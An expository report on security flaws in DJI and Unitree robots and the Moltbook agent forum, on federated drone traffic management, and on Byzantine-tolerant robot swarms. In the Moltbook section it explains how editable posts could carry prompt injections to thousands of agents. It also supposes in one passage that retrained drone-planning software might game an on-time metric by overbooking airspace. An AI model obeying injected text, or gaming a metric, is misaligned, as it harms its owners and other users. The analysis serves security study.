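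The evidence is stronger for access to floor plans than for control of the robots, cameras and microphones. The reporter watched Azdoufal produce an accurate floor plan of a colleague's home using only the robot's serial number. Azdoufal said he could also steer other people's robots and use their cameras and microphones, and that he had tested this with a friend, but DJI had blocked that access before the demonstration. The company concedes that strangers could in theory have watched live video, but says this was extremely rare.

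DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January, but Azdoufal doubts this. The company repaired its servers in two steps, on 8 and 10 February 2026. Between the two repairs, it told The Verge that it had resolved the issue. About half an hour later, the reporter saw thousands of robots appear on Azdoufal's map. DJI later explained that the first repair had not reached all its server nodes. A service that one company controls can still run on many computers, and a repair can miss some of them.

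By the next morning, Azdoufal's program could not reach any robots, including his own. The owners had nothing to install because the fault was on DJI's side. This was convenient, but it also left them no practical way to notice a stranger reading their floor plans or to check DJI's claim that the problem was over.

DJI stressed that the robots had always encrypted their messages in transit, but encryption does not help if the server then sends the messages to the wrong customer. The Romo already held three security certifications, according to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, so a certificate is weak evidence that a server's permissions are correct.

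Other makers have had similar security problems. According to The Verge, hackers used Ecovacs vacuum cleaners to chase pets and shout racist abuse in 2024. In 2025, South Korean agencies reported security flaws involving cameras or photos in models from three makers, but they rated Samsung's and LG's models highly, so better security is evidently possible in these products.

In September 2026, DJI introduced a second-generation Romo with a "Local Data Mode" that cuts the robot's internet connection entirely, as reported in TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum*. The mode gives owners some control over their robots, but DJI cannot send fixes to a robot while it is offline.

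### Unitree's robots

On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw shared by two robot dogs and two humanoids from Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw was in the Bluetooth connection an owner uses to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. The robots relied on built-in encryption keys that had become public, and they did not properly check the data they received. This let someone nearby take over a robot completely without going through a server.

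The researchers said an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them. But the program they published only restarted a robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* cautioned that real spread would depend on how owners set up and updated their machines.

A simple model shows why. Suppose an infected robot comes within range of *k* others before somebody repairs it, and a share *v* of those are still vulnerable. On average, it infects

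R = *kv*

other robots. The infection tends to grow if R is above 1 and die out if R is below 1. In a warehouse where *k* = 20, more than 95% of the robots need the repair before R falls below 1. In private homes, *k* might be 0.5, and one infection would then lead to a total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 infected robots on average, even if nobody had installed anything. A server flaw has no such threshold, because distance makes no difference to it.

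Better evidence that the infection could spread came in August 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Olivier Laflamme, another security researcher, found a different way into Unitree's G1 humanoid and tested an attack from one robot on another. He had only two robots, both in the same room, so the test gives little evidence of how far an infection would travel. Laflamme warned that an attacker could switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds.

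His method relied partly on a mistake much like DJI's. Unitree's cloud would unlock a robot's key for any logged-in customer, without checking whether that customer owned the robot. The company added the check within about two months and paid him $5,000 in rewards. He called the cooperation close to ideal.

Unitree had reacted differently the year before. Makris and Finisterre first contacted it in May 2025, and it stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Fixing a robot's own software takes longer than fixing a server because the update has to reach each machine. Makris also pointed out that an attacker could stop an already infected robot from installing the update.

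The best-known precedent is Mirai, a malicious program that took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers in 2016, mainly by trying factory-set passwords. Attackers then used the devices to flood websites and internet services with traffic. The devices had many makers and owners and no server in common, but they shared a weakness. Once the devices were infected, the attackers could control them centrally from a server the attackers owned.

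### Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum, launched on 28 January 2026, where software agents post, comment and vote. It looks closer to a distributed network at first, because the agents run on their owners' computers or servers. Many of the early agents used OpenClaw, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as open-source software for building agents that can act through outside tools and services with little supervision.

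To sign an agent up to the site, a person tells it to read an instruction file that explains how to register and take part, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). The site gives the agent an access key and recommends that it return every 30 minutes to check notifications, read posts, reply and vote. OpenClaw agents gain "skills" in much the same way. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of job.

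Adding a skill to someone else's agent gives the skill's author some influence over that agent. If agents reread Moltbook's instruction file on later visits, the site's operator could change how those agents behave on thousands of computers by editing one page.

Counts of the agents on Moltbook vary widely. The site claimed 1.5 million registered agents within days of its launch, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, or 88 agents per person (*Hacking Moltbook*). Anyone could register huge numbers of agents with a short script, and people could post while pretending to be agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents. On 1 October 2026, the site reported 2.92 million agents, including 214,000 that it had verified and linked to a person.

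Everyone on Moltbook depended on its database, which is better evidence of centralisation than the number of owners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* takes the figure of 17,000 owners as a sign of heavy centralisation. The figure shows that ownership was more concentrated than the site's own number suggested, but 17,000 people who act separately do not govern a network.

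Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all the site's code. Wiz found a database key in the public web page's code. The key gave access to the entire database because the site lacked the rules that should have limited it. Wiz could read the access tokens of all registered agents, 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations. Some of the conversations contained keys to unrelated services that agents had shared with one another. An intruder with an agent's token could post as that agent.

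Wiz could also edit existing posts, and changed one to prove it. This was more dangerous than the leak because the agents read the posts, and a language model may follow instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read (a "prompt injection"). An intruder could have rewritten a popular post and reached thousands of agents without breaking into their owners' computers. Wiz does not report that anyone did so, and the damage would have depended on what each owner allowed their agent to do.

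Wiz reported the problem late on 31 January, and the site closed the last gap just under three hours later. The first repair protected the private data but left the posts open to editing. The repairs secured the database, but Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Moltbook has since added a test meant to keep humans out, but a person can set up a program to pass it and then decide what the program posts. Proposed agent identity schemes are meant to solve this problem.

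On 10 March, Meta, the owner of Facebook, said it had agreed to buy Moltbook (Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026)). In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* (2026), Meta praised its "always-on directory" for connecting agents. The deal changed who owned the platform but not who owned the agents using it.

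The site is still running, and a few accounts write much of its content. In Exame's sample of posts from June to September, ten accounts wrote 52%, compared with 6% for the ten most active accounts in the early weeks. One account averaged 410 posts a day, although the public limit of one every 30 minutes allows only 48. Moltbook had decided either to exempt such accounts or to stop enforcing the limit, but Exame could not establish which.

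### Server repairs and robot repairs

| Flaw | Where the repair was needed | How long it took | What owners had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | DJI's servers | From late January to 10 February 2026 | Nothing |
| Unitree, disclosed in 2025 | Each robot | Reported in May; not yet sent out on 29 September | Protect the robot until the update arrived |
| Unitree's missing ownership check, 2026 | Unitree's cloud | About two months | Nothing |
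| Moltbook | The site's database | Under three hours | Nothing to close the gap, though leaked keys to other services needed replacing |

The server repairs needed little from owners because one company controlled the server they all shared. Splitting the Romo's service among 7,000 households would probably have made its security worse, since few of them could run a message broker safely. But this advantage of central control depends on the company responding. In the summer of 2025, Unitree's customers could get repairs only from Unitree, which had stopped answering the people who knew about the flaw.

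### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to secure their products. It covers a broad range of hardware and software that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Robot vacuum cleaners and humanoids on the EU market fit that description.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting (NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)). This duty also covers products sold before the rest of the Act applies (Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026)), so it includes robots already in people's homes.

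Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to build security into a product's design and default settings, and deal with vulnerabilities throughout its life. According to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, some products that are particularly relevant to cybersecurity may need an assessment by an outside body before they go on sale. National authorities will enforce the rules.

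The reporting duty alone might have changed little in the robot cases. DJI attributed nearly all the activity it found to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". Unless one of those exceptions was a real attack, there was no active exploitation to report. The duties that start in 2027 are more relevant, because a manufacturer that stopped answering researchers about a serious flaw, as Unitree did, would struggle to argue that it was handling its vulnerabilities.

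The Act can also cover mistakes on servers, because its definition of a product includes remote data processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs in order to work. Moltbook fits this definition less easily, since it is a website and not part of a device or program that somebody buys.

Much still depends on the owners, who must install any updates that are not automatic and who decide which networks a robot may join. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised Unitree's customers to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. That is sound advice for a laboratory, but many households would not know how to follow it. The Act does not give owners a vote on changes to the service, so a customer who dislikes one can usually only disconnect the robot or stop using it. The owner of an agent also chooses which passwords to give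 it, and if the agent has already shared one, repairing Moltbook's database will not make it secret again.

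## Drone traffic managed by many service providers

In the suburbs of Dallas, Texas, the rival companies Wing and Flytrex each run their own delivery drones and computers. Their software exchanges flight plans so that the drones can share the airspace, and the companies follow one technical standard and consult one index of flights. DJI's robot vacuum cleaners, by contrast, had thousands of owners but depended on one company's servers. The Dallas network is the most developed example of a federated regime.

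### Why air traffic controllers do not direct small drones

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft one at a time, but drone delivery produces too many short flights for that. According to *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026), the two companies made about 8,000 flights in January and February 2026 at two suburban sites where their airspace overlaps, or about 260 on each of 31 active days. If each flight took two minutes of a controller's attention, these two sites would require more than eight hours of controller time a day.

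Most of these drones also fly where controllers provide no service. Drone traffic management, usually called UTM, covers flights up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) above the ground. ICAO's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a US government paper presented to the UN's aviation agency, describes UTM as separate from air traffic control and complementary to it. Operators and their service providers coordinate the flights, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees them. NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance* (2020) likewise reasons that the system should not burden controllers, but that the existing authorities should keep their power over the airspace.

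A service provider files flight plans for an operator and checks them against everyone else's. Wing does this for its own drones, while ANRA Technologies sells the service to others, including the delivery company Manna and the police in Arlington, Texas. The providers follow F3548, a 2021 standard from the international standards body ASTM that sets out their duties and the messages they exchange. They use an index from InterUSS, an open-source software project. InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization* describes the index as a simple service for separate providers to share flight information and coordinate.

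### One flight, step by step

Before a drone carries a meal across town, its provider describes the flight as one or more volumes of airspace, each with an outline on the map, a lower and upper altitude, and a start and end time. Two volumes conflict only if they overlap on the map, in altitude and in time, so two drones can use the same street ten minutes apart.

The provider then asks the index which other plans overlap its own. For each one, the index returns a short entry with the flight's identifier, responsible provider, start and end times, and status. To get the exact route, the first provider has to contact the other one directly. The reply contains the exact volumes, the flight's priority and a version number, which changes whenever the plan does. The index also stores the version number but does not give it to other providers, so they can get it only together with the details.

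The provider now adjusts its plan if necessary and submits it to the index with a list of all the version numbers it has collected. The index looks up every plan that overlaps the new one. If O is the set of those plans, *v*(*p*) the current version number of a plan *p*, and K the submitted list, the index accepts the new plan only if

*v*(*p*) ∈ K for every *p* in O

The index rejects a plan if even one version number is missing or outdated. InterUSS tests this automatically by filing one plan and then an overlapping plan that omits the first one's version number. To pass, the index must reject the second plan and name the first in its reply.

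After the index accepts a flight plan, it lists the other providers that have asked for updates about the area, and the plan's provider sends them the details. When the flight is about to start, the provider changes the plan's status to active, and the index repeats the check. A robot swarm coordinates without a shared index, so it has no place to run such a check.

### Two providers plan the same corridor

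Suppose providers A and B each want to send a drone south along the same corridor at the same height. Each drone spends three minutes in the northern half and three in the southern half. A wants to start at 10:10 and B at 10:12.

| Time | Event | Plans in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Both providers ask the index about the corridor | None |
| 10:00:02 | A submits its plan and has no version numbers to cite | A's, version a1 |
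| 10:00:03 | B submits its plan without citing a1; the index rejects it and names A's plan | A's, version a1 |
| 10:00:04 | B asks A for the details and receives them with the number a1 | A's, version a1 |
| 10:00:06 | B submits a plan that starts two minutes later and cites a1 | A's, version a1; B's, version b1 |

B's first plan conflicted with A's for one minute in each half. After the delay, A's drone leaves each half one minute before B's enters.

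B still has to cite a1, because a provider may give the index one large box instead of the exact volumes. A's box covers the whole corridor from 10:10 to 10:16, and B's covers it from 10:14 to 10:20. The boxes overlap for two minutes, although the drones are never in the same half. If A had changed its plan at 10:00:05, a1 would have been out of date and the index would have rejected B again.

Database engineers call this method optimistic concurrency control. Providers plan without locking the corridor, and the index checks only at the end whether anything has changed. A provider that crashes while planning therefore does not block the corridor for others. But providers in busy airspace may have to submit a plan several times.

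The check also doesn't ensure that B avoided the conflict. At 10:00:06, B could have submitted its original plan with a1, and the index would have accepted it, because the version number shows only that B obtained A's details. Detecting the conflict would require the exact volumes, which the index doesn't hold. Leaving them out protects privacy, since a delivery route ends at somebody's home, but it makes the safety of the whole system depend on each provider's own calculations.

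### First come, first served

A got its preferred time because its message arrived one second before B's. Between flights of equal priority, the plan filed first stands and the later one must avoid it. This rule is easy to apply, and a two-minute delay to a meal does little harm. But over many flights, the rule favours companies that know their schedule in advance. A pharmacy that restocks a clinic every morning can file early, while a restaurant has to wait for its customers to order. If cancelling costs nothing, a company can also book more airspace than it needs.

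The shape of the volumes matters as well. Suppose a drone takes *T* minutes to fly *L* kilometres, and its provider divides the route into *n* equal volumes with a margin of *b* minutes before and after each. The booking then takes up

*L*(*T*/*n* + 2*b*)

kilometre-minutes of the corridor. For a 6 km flight of six minutes with half-minute margins, a single volume takes up 42 kilometre-minutes, and six volumes take up only 12. Nothing in the version check rewards the provider for choosing six.

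CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* used simulations and live flights to study, for the FAA, how choices about flight priorities, the division of volumes, airspace restrictions and the rules for resolving conflicts affected the whole system. NASA's concept also lets operators negotiate in certain cases to share an overlapping volume without changing their plans.

A fair system also needs levels of priority, so that a drone carrying a defibrillator does not have to wait behind one delivering food. These levels were among the first things the US participants had to settle, but in its September 2025 paper to ICAO, the FAA still listed prioritisation as a capability to add. The delivery company DroneUp describes one approach in a requirements document. If a high-priority flight conflicts with one already in the air, the software alerts the operator, but priority never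 overrides the pilot's control of the drone.

### When a drone leaves its plan

Wind or a weak battery can force a drone out of its volumes. Under F3548, its plan then becomes "nonconforming" if the provider expects the drone to return to it, or "contingent" if not. In either case, other providers can request the drone's live position where that service is available, and the drone's own provider can file new volumes without citing any version numbers. This exception is necessary because rejecting a plan does not remove a drone that is already in the air, but it exempts the flights most likely to cause a collision from the version check.

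The first US deployment included only part of this. According to Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, a summary of a Virginia Tech report, it covered "aggregated" conformance monitoring, which measures how well drones keep to their plans over many flights, and detecting conflicts between plans. The FAA's September 2025 paper still listed live monitoring to benefit other providers as a future addition.

How much this matters depends on how often drones stray. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) examines when pre-flight coordination is not enough to meet a safety target. According to the safety case in the ASTM standard, such coordination makes collisions between drones 100 to 1,000 times less likely.

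A rough calculation, simpler than theirs, shows how demanding that claim is. Assume that coordination removes all risk between two drones that keep to their plans, and none if either strays. If a share *f* of flights stray, the share of the original risk that remains is

1 − (1 − *f*)² ≈ 2*f*

A hundredfold reduction then requires that no more than one flight in 200 strays from its plan, and a thousandfold reduction no more than one in 2,000. These limits are probably too strict, because a real drone that drifts a few metres is less dangerous than one with no plan. Coordination is also only the first layer of protection in NASA's concept, and later layers can prevent collisions during flight. But an operator cannot know how much protection the plans provide unless it knows how often its flights stray.

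### The evidence from Dallas

Flytrex and Wing began regular shared operations in May 2025. By early 2026, they were flying at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, for more than ten hours a day. One Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's area in Wylie. Flytrex reports that the system resolved every potential conflict between flight plans and that there were no airspace conflicts.

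These are the company's own figures, and "zero conflicts" mainly shows that the software did its job of stopping providers from filing conflicting plans. The figures McNabb reports do not include how often drones left their volumes, how close any two drones came or how long flights had to wait. Even if "no conflicts" meant no dangerous encounters, 8,000 flights would be a small sample. When an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Here that is one in roughly 2,700 flights, and a busy delivery company could make that many flights within weeks.

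Butterworth-Hayes reports in *One year on* that the US programme had no major safety incidents in its first year, which began in June 2024. However, system failures at some providers that were still qualifying prevented the authorisation of new flights elsewhere in the network. Industry participants told him that such failures were very rare and that they dealt with them quickly.

The version check probably explains how one company's failure could spread. If provider A's server is down, B cannot get the version number of A's plan, so B cannot file an overlapping plan of its own. This is the safe way to fail, since B's drone stays on the ground instead of taking off unchecked. But it also makes every company dependent on the others' servers. Suppose each server works 99.9% of the time, failures are independent, and a flight needs details from *k* other providers. All of them will answer with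 probability

0.999*ᵏ*

Each day, B is unable to file for about a minute and a half if there is one other provider, and for about 23 minutes if there are 16. Few flights would overlap the plans of 16 providers, but delivery companies tend to choose the same suburbs.

The participants could reduce this problem by agreeing on when a silent provider counts as unavailable and what the others may then do. FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) called this "availability arbitration" and identified it as a gap in how companies had implemented the standard. The index is another possible point of failure. Its software allows several organisations to run synchronised copies, but in September 2025 the FAA still listed this arrangement among its future plans.

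ResilienX's *Security and Performance Monitoring for UTM Ecosystems* concludes that decentralisation is itself a risk, because existing systems lack comprehensive real-time checks. ResilienX sells monitoring technology, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The outages show that a failure at one company can affect the rest, but they are also evidence that the participants noticed the failures and dealt with them.

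### Who admits a provider, and who can remove one

A new provider in the United States needs approval from both the regulator and the industry. The FAA reviews the service and, if satisfied, issues a letter of acceptance. Wing and Zipline received the first two in July 2024, and ANRA and DroneUp followed that autumn. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires a provider that wants to detect conflicts to submit a report from an accepted automated test.

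The industry's part begins with a governance agreement, which covers participation and disputes and created two committees, according to Virginia Tech's *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025). The operational committee handles admissions and administration, and the technical committee develops new features. Every provider that has signed has a representative, and the FAA and NASA send observers. According to Autonomy Global's *Approving UTM Services*, a newcomer signs the agreement, becomes an observer on the committees and must complete automated tests within 60 days, with an automatic 30-day extension. Some newcomers missed the extended deadline, and in 2025 the committee was considering a longer one.

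Participating companies therefore help decide whether future competitors can join, and they would benefit from a slow or demanding process. The published standard and automated tests limit this danger, because a rejected company can cite its test results. The number of participants has grown from five at the start to 17 in January 2026, so the process has evidently not kept everyone out.

Removing a provider is harder to do well. A provider needs a digital token to use the index or another provider's server. Each token lasts an hour at most, so whoever issues them can shut a provider out within about an hour. In slides for the industry consortium, the FAA left the companies to agree among themselves on rules for departures and for withdrawing access. But if an excluded provider's drones keep flying, the other companies can no longer see their flight plans, and the airspace becomes more dangerous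 than before. Expelling a provider therefore improves safety only if the operator or the FAA also grounds the drones.

The FAA does not watch every flight, but the system is designed to give it operational data on demand. After a collision, investigators would want to know which version of each plan the providers had exchanged, and when. The FAA's slides recommend that the index require digitally signed messages, which would make it hard for a provider to deny having sent a plan. These records would help establish whether a drone left its volumes or a provider miscalculated, and so which company should be held responsible for the harm.

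### American and European rules

US companies still need individual approvals to fly drones beyond their operator's sight, but the FAA proposed general rules for these flights in August 2025. Part 108 would cover operators, requiring permits for smaller, lower-risk operations and certificates for larger or more complex ones, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2025). Part 146 would cover service providers, which would need an FAA certificate as well as authorisation for each service, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. An operator could act as its own provider if it went through the same approval process.

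The FAA sent the final text of Part 108 to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way when AVweb reported on the legal deadline of 7 December (*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final rule may not differ much from the proposal. A senior Transportation Department official said in July that the department would publish very much what was already public (FedScoop, *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

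Part 108 would also bring drones closer to other aircraft. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that it would allow flights in controlled airspace, including near airports. The index contains only drone flights, so a provider cannot use it to avoid a helicopter. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, even though their pilots may be unable to see the drones. AVweb reports that the US Government Accountability Office has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

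The European Union has had general rules for longer. Its U-space Regulation, (EU) 2021/664, has applied since January 2023. Each member state decides which parts of its airspace become "U-space". Drone operators in these areas must use a certified service provider, which authorises each flight. Providers give priority to special operations, such as police and rescue flights, and process other requests of equal priority in the order they arrive.

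A common information service gives everyone in a U-space the same basic data, including the airspace's boundaries, current restrictions and the list of certified providers. A state may appoint a single organisation to run this service, in which case a wrong restriction in its data would affect every provider at once. Several competing providers, rather than the information service, can authorise flights, and they have to exchange their flight plans with one another much as they do in Texas. Butterworth-Hayes is therefore only partly right to call the European design centralised in contrast to the American one.

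The larger difference is who decides which providers to admit. In Europe a public authority certifies them, whereas the US system combines a federal review with an agreement among companies. Part 146 would move the United States towards the European model. ANRA's chief executive, Amit Ganjoo, expects Europe to have fewer providers because certification there is somewhat harder. Autonomy Global's *The Global State of UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* found in early 2025 that Europe had clear rules but was slower to start commercial operations. The single information service is at most part of the reason for the slower start, since states can choose not to have one.

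### How far the drones adapt

Flytrex's and Wing's software automatically changes flight paths when plans conflict, but it does this through planning rather than learning. Public accounts of the Dallas operations do not describe drones whose behaviour changes with experience, so the results there provide little evidence of how well a federated regime works with self-improving members.

The version numbers in the index belong to flight plans, not to the software that produced them. If a company retrained the program that flies its drones, the index would treat the next plan like the last. If the new program held its course less well in wind, the change would show up only as more flights outside their volumes, and only if somebody counted them. InterUSS's tools can monitor providers continuously after admission, according to CANSO's *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived*, but they measure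 the performance of the provider's service, not how the drones fly.

Learning could also affect the bookings. If a company trained its planning software to maximise the share of deliveries that arrive on time, the software might start to book large volumes early and cancel the ones it did not need. Every plan would pass the version check and no drone would leave its volumes, but competitors' customers would wait longer. The committees could charge for cancellations or limit the size of volumes. However, updating the governance framework takes 90 days, and a company that retrains its software every night could change its booking behaviour 90 times before the new rule took effect.

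## Robot swarms without a central controller

Each robot in a swarm acts on its own sensor readings and on messages from nearby robots, without a shared index of flights like the one delivery drones in Dallas use to coordinate. The group's behaviour emerges from these local exchanges. Swarms are therefore a good test of a distributed regime, although the evidence so far comes from laboratories and simulations. When Winfield, Swana and colleagues finished *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (2025) in late 2024, they knew of no commercial swarm, but they cite a forecast that swarms will be at work in agriculture and inspection by 2030.

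### Agreement by averaging

Suppose robots spread across a field each measure the moisture of the soil and need one shared figure to decide whether to irrigate. In the simplest method, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values:

*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = Σ *wᵢⱼ* *xⱼ*(*t*)

Here *xⱼ*(*t*) is robot *j*'s value in round *t*, the sum covers robot *i* and its neighbours, and the weights *w* add up to 1. If three robots hold 10, 20 and 30, are all in contact and use equal weights, they all reach 20 after one round. Robots that are not all in contact need more rounds, but their values still converge if a chain of links connects every pair.

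When robots agree on a value by repeatedly averaging their readings, one faulty robot can pull the others toward its own value. Suppose two robots start at 20 and a third sends 90 in every round. The first two move to 43.3, then to 58.9, and after ten rounds they are at 88.8. The third robot may belong to a saboteur or may have a sensor stuck at 90. In either case, engineers call it a Byzantine member, which means it sends false or inconsistent information.

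### How many Byzantine members a group can tolerate

In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement if up to *f* of them are traitors.

A group of three robots cannot tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose robot A tells B and C whether to irrigate. B receives "yes" from A, but C reports that A said "no". B cannot tell whether A sent two different orders or C is misreporting. A may be working properly, so B has to follow the order it received and irrigate. For the same reason, C has to follow the "no" it received. If A is faulty, B irrigates and C does not. A fourth robot solves the problem, because B, C and D can compare what each received from A and follow the majority.

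The proof that 3*f* + 1 members are enough assumes that every message arrives intact and that the receiver knows who sent it and can detect a missing message. The basic method also needs a direct link between every pair of members, which small robots with short-range radios rarely have. The number of messages grows quickly too. Sharing one robot's value takes nine messages in a group of four, but 156 in a group of seven that has to tolerate two traitors.

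The limit stays the same even if the participants need to agree only roughly, for instance on a time of attack to within ten minutes. Cryptographic signatures remove the limit, because C cannot alter an order that A has signed. But a signature proves only who sent a value, so a robot with a stuck sensor can still sign a wrong reading of 90 and send it to everyone.

### Discarding the extremes

A filtering rule called W-MSR (Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced), usually cited to a 2013 paper by LeBlanc and colleagues, needs only messages between neighbours. Each robot discards the *F* highest of the values above its own and the *F* lowest of those below. If either side has fewer than *F* values, the robot discards all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

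If a robot holds the value 20 and receives 19, 21, 22 and 90, the plain average of the five values is 34.4. With *F* = 1, the robot discards 19 and 90 and averages the remaining 20, 21 and 22 to get 21.

The 19 was probably a good reading, so the filter discards some useful information. It also lets through false values that are not extreme, such as 21.5. According to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), W-MSR guarantees only that the cooperative robots settle on a value between their lowest and highest starting values, provided the network is robust enough. If those starting values ranged from 15 to 35 and the true value is 25, an answer of 16 would still satisfy the guarantee.

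*Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) defines "robust enough" exactly. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of its members, at least one group contains a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. W-MSR is guaranteed to work if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust and no normal robot has more than *F* Byzantine neighbours.

*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that having many links does not guarantee agreement. Suppose ten robots hold the value 20 and ten hold 30. Each is linked to every other robot in its own group and to one in the other. With *F* = 1, every robot discards the single value from the other group as extreme, so no value ever changes. The two groups never agree, even though all 20 robots work properly and each has ten neighbours.

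The condition also requires a larger swarm than Lamport's limit does. If 4*F* robots are split in half, each robot has at most 2*F* neighbours in the other half, which is one too few. The condition therefore requires at least 4*F* + 1 robots. When *F* = 3, that is 13 robots, compared with 10 under Lamport's limit. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the stronger condition as a trade-off for a method that robots can compute with local information.

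Checking the condition is also hard, because no known method does it quickly for every large network and the links change whenever the robots move. Designers can instead start from a pattern of links with known robustness, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to get the most robustness from the fewest links. The robots must then keep to that pattern, and someone must decide in advance how many Byzantine neighbours to allow for.

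### Charging robots for their messages

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) made false reports cost robots tokens. They let up to 24 small wheeled robots drive at random over a floor of black and white tiles. The robots had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25%, and could exchange messages only within about 10 cm.

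Each robot kept a copy of a blockchain, a shared record in which every block of entries contains a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old entry invalidates all the later ones. The blockchain also held a smart contract, a program that every robot ran with the same result.

To submit an estimate, a robot paid the contract 40 tokens. Once the contract had as many estimates as there were robots, it discarded those too far from the swarm's current average and computed a new average from the rest. Robots with accepted estimates got their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens the others lost. If the contract rejected three of 16 estimates, the other 13 robots each gained about nine tokens. Every robot also received a basic income of 20 tokens, but at longer and longer intervals, so a robot whose estimates kept being rejected soon could not afford to submit more.

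When nine of 24 robots were Byzantine and all nine reported 0% white, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. Averaging all the reports would have given an answer about nine points too low. The swarm took longer to agree when it had more Byzantine members. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below three points.

The sources disagree on how far an estimate could be from the average before the contract rejected it. The 2023 paper gives the limit as 20 percentage points, but a later paper by a team that includes all three researchers gives it as 10. A rough calculation suggests that 10 is correct. If nine Byzantine robots report 0% and the other 15 robots report 25%, the first average is 15.6%. With a limit of 20 points, the contract would accept both groups and the average would stay at 15.6%. With a limit of 10, it would reject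 only the zeros. If there were ten Byzantine robots, the first average would be 14.6%, and the contract would start rejecting correct estimates as well. The researchers tried at most nine Byzantine robots out of 24, which may be close to the most this contract could handle.

The blockchain used about 26% of each robot's processor capacity and up to 16% of its memory, which these simple machines could spare. Delay is a more serious problem, because a new block takes at least 15 seconds, and longer if robots are out of contact. The contract can therefore settle an estimate that robots build up slowly, but it is too slow to help them avoid collisions. The method was also slightly unfair. In one simulated run, two normal robots sent poor estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens than the others afterwards.

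### Swarms that admit strangers

Strobel and colleagues fixed the list of members before each run. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, let robots join during the run and gave the members a vote on whom to remove. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that runs itself through smart contracts.)

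They first showed how to get round the older contract. A Byzantine robot can read the contract's limit and report nine points below the current average each time, which the contract accepts. If such robots make up a share *b* of the estimates and the rest report the truth, the average comes to rest below the truth by

9*b*/(1 − *b*) percentage points

For *b* = 1/3, that is 4.5 points. In one of Zakir and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the swarm behaved this way and the error stayed within five points, which is consistent with the formula.

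Under the new system, each robot checks the others' recent estimates roughly every eight minutes, using criteria it need not reveal. If enough robots propose a vote, each eligible robot submits a list of suspects. The contract removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists and has at least five votes against it. A newcomer can vote only after it has contributed a set number of valid estimates. The researchers compared probation periods of one and ten estimates.

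| Starting swarm | Newcomers | Probation of ten estimates | Probation of one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 normal, 4 Byzantine | Three per removal, half of them Byzantine on average | Fewer normal robots removed | More normal robots removed |
| 12 normal | All Byzantine: some at set times, two more per removal | Byzantine share peaked at 80%, then fell below 33% | Byzantine share reached 100% and stayed high |
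| 12 normal | Half Byzantine on average: some at set times, two more per removal | Evasive Byzantine robots almost eliminated | More of them remained |

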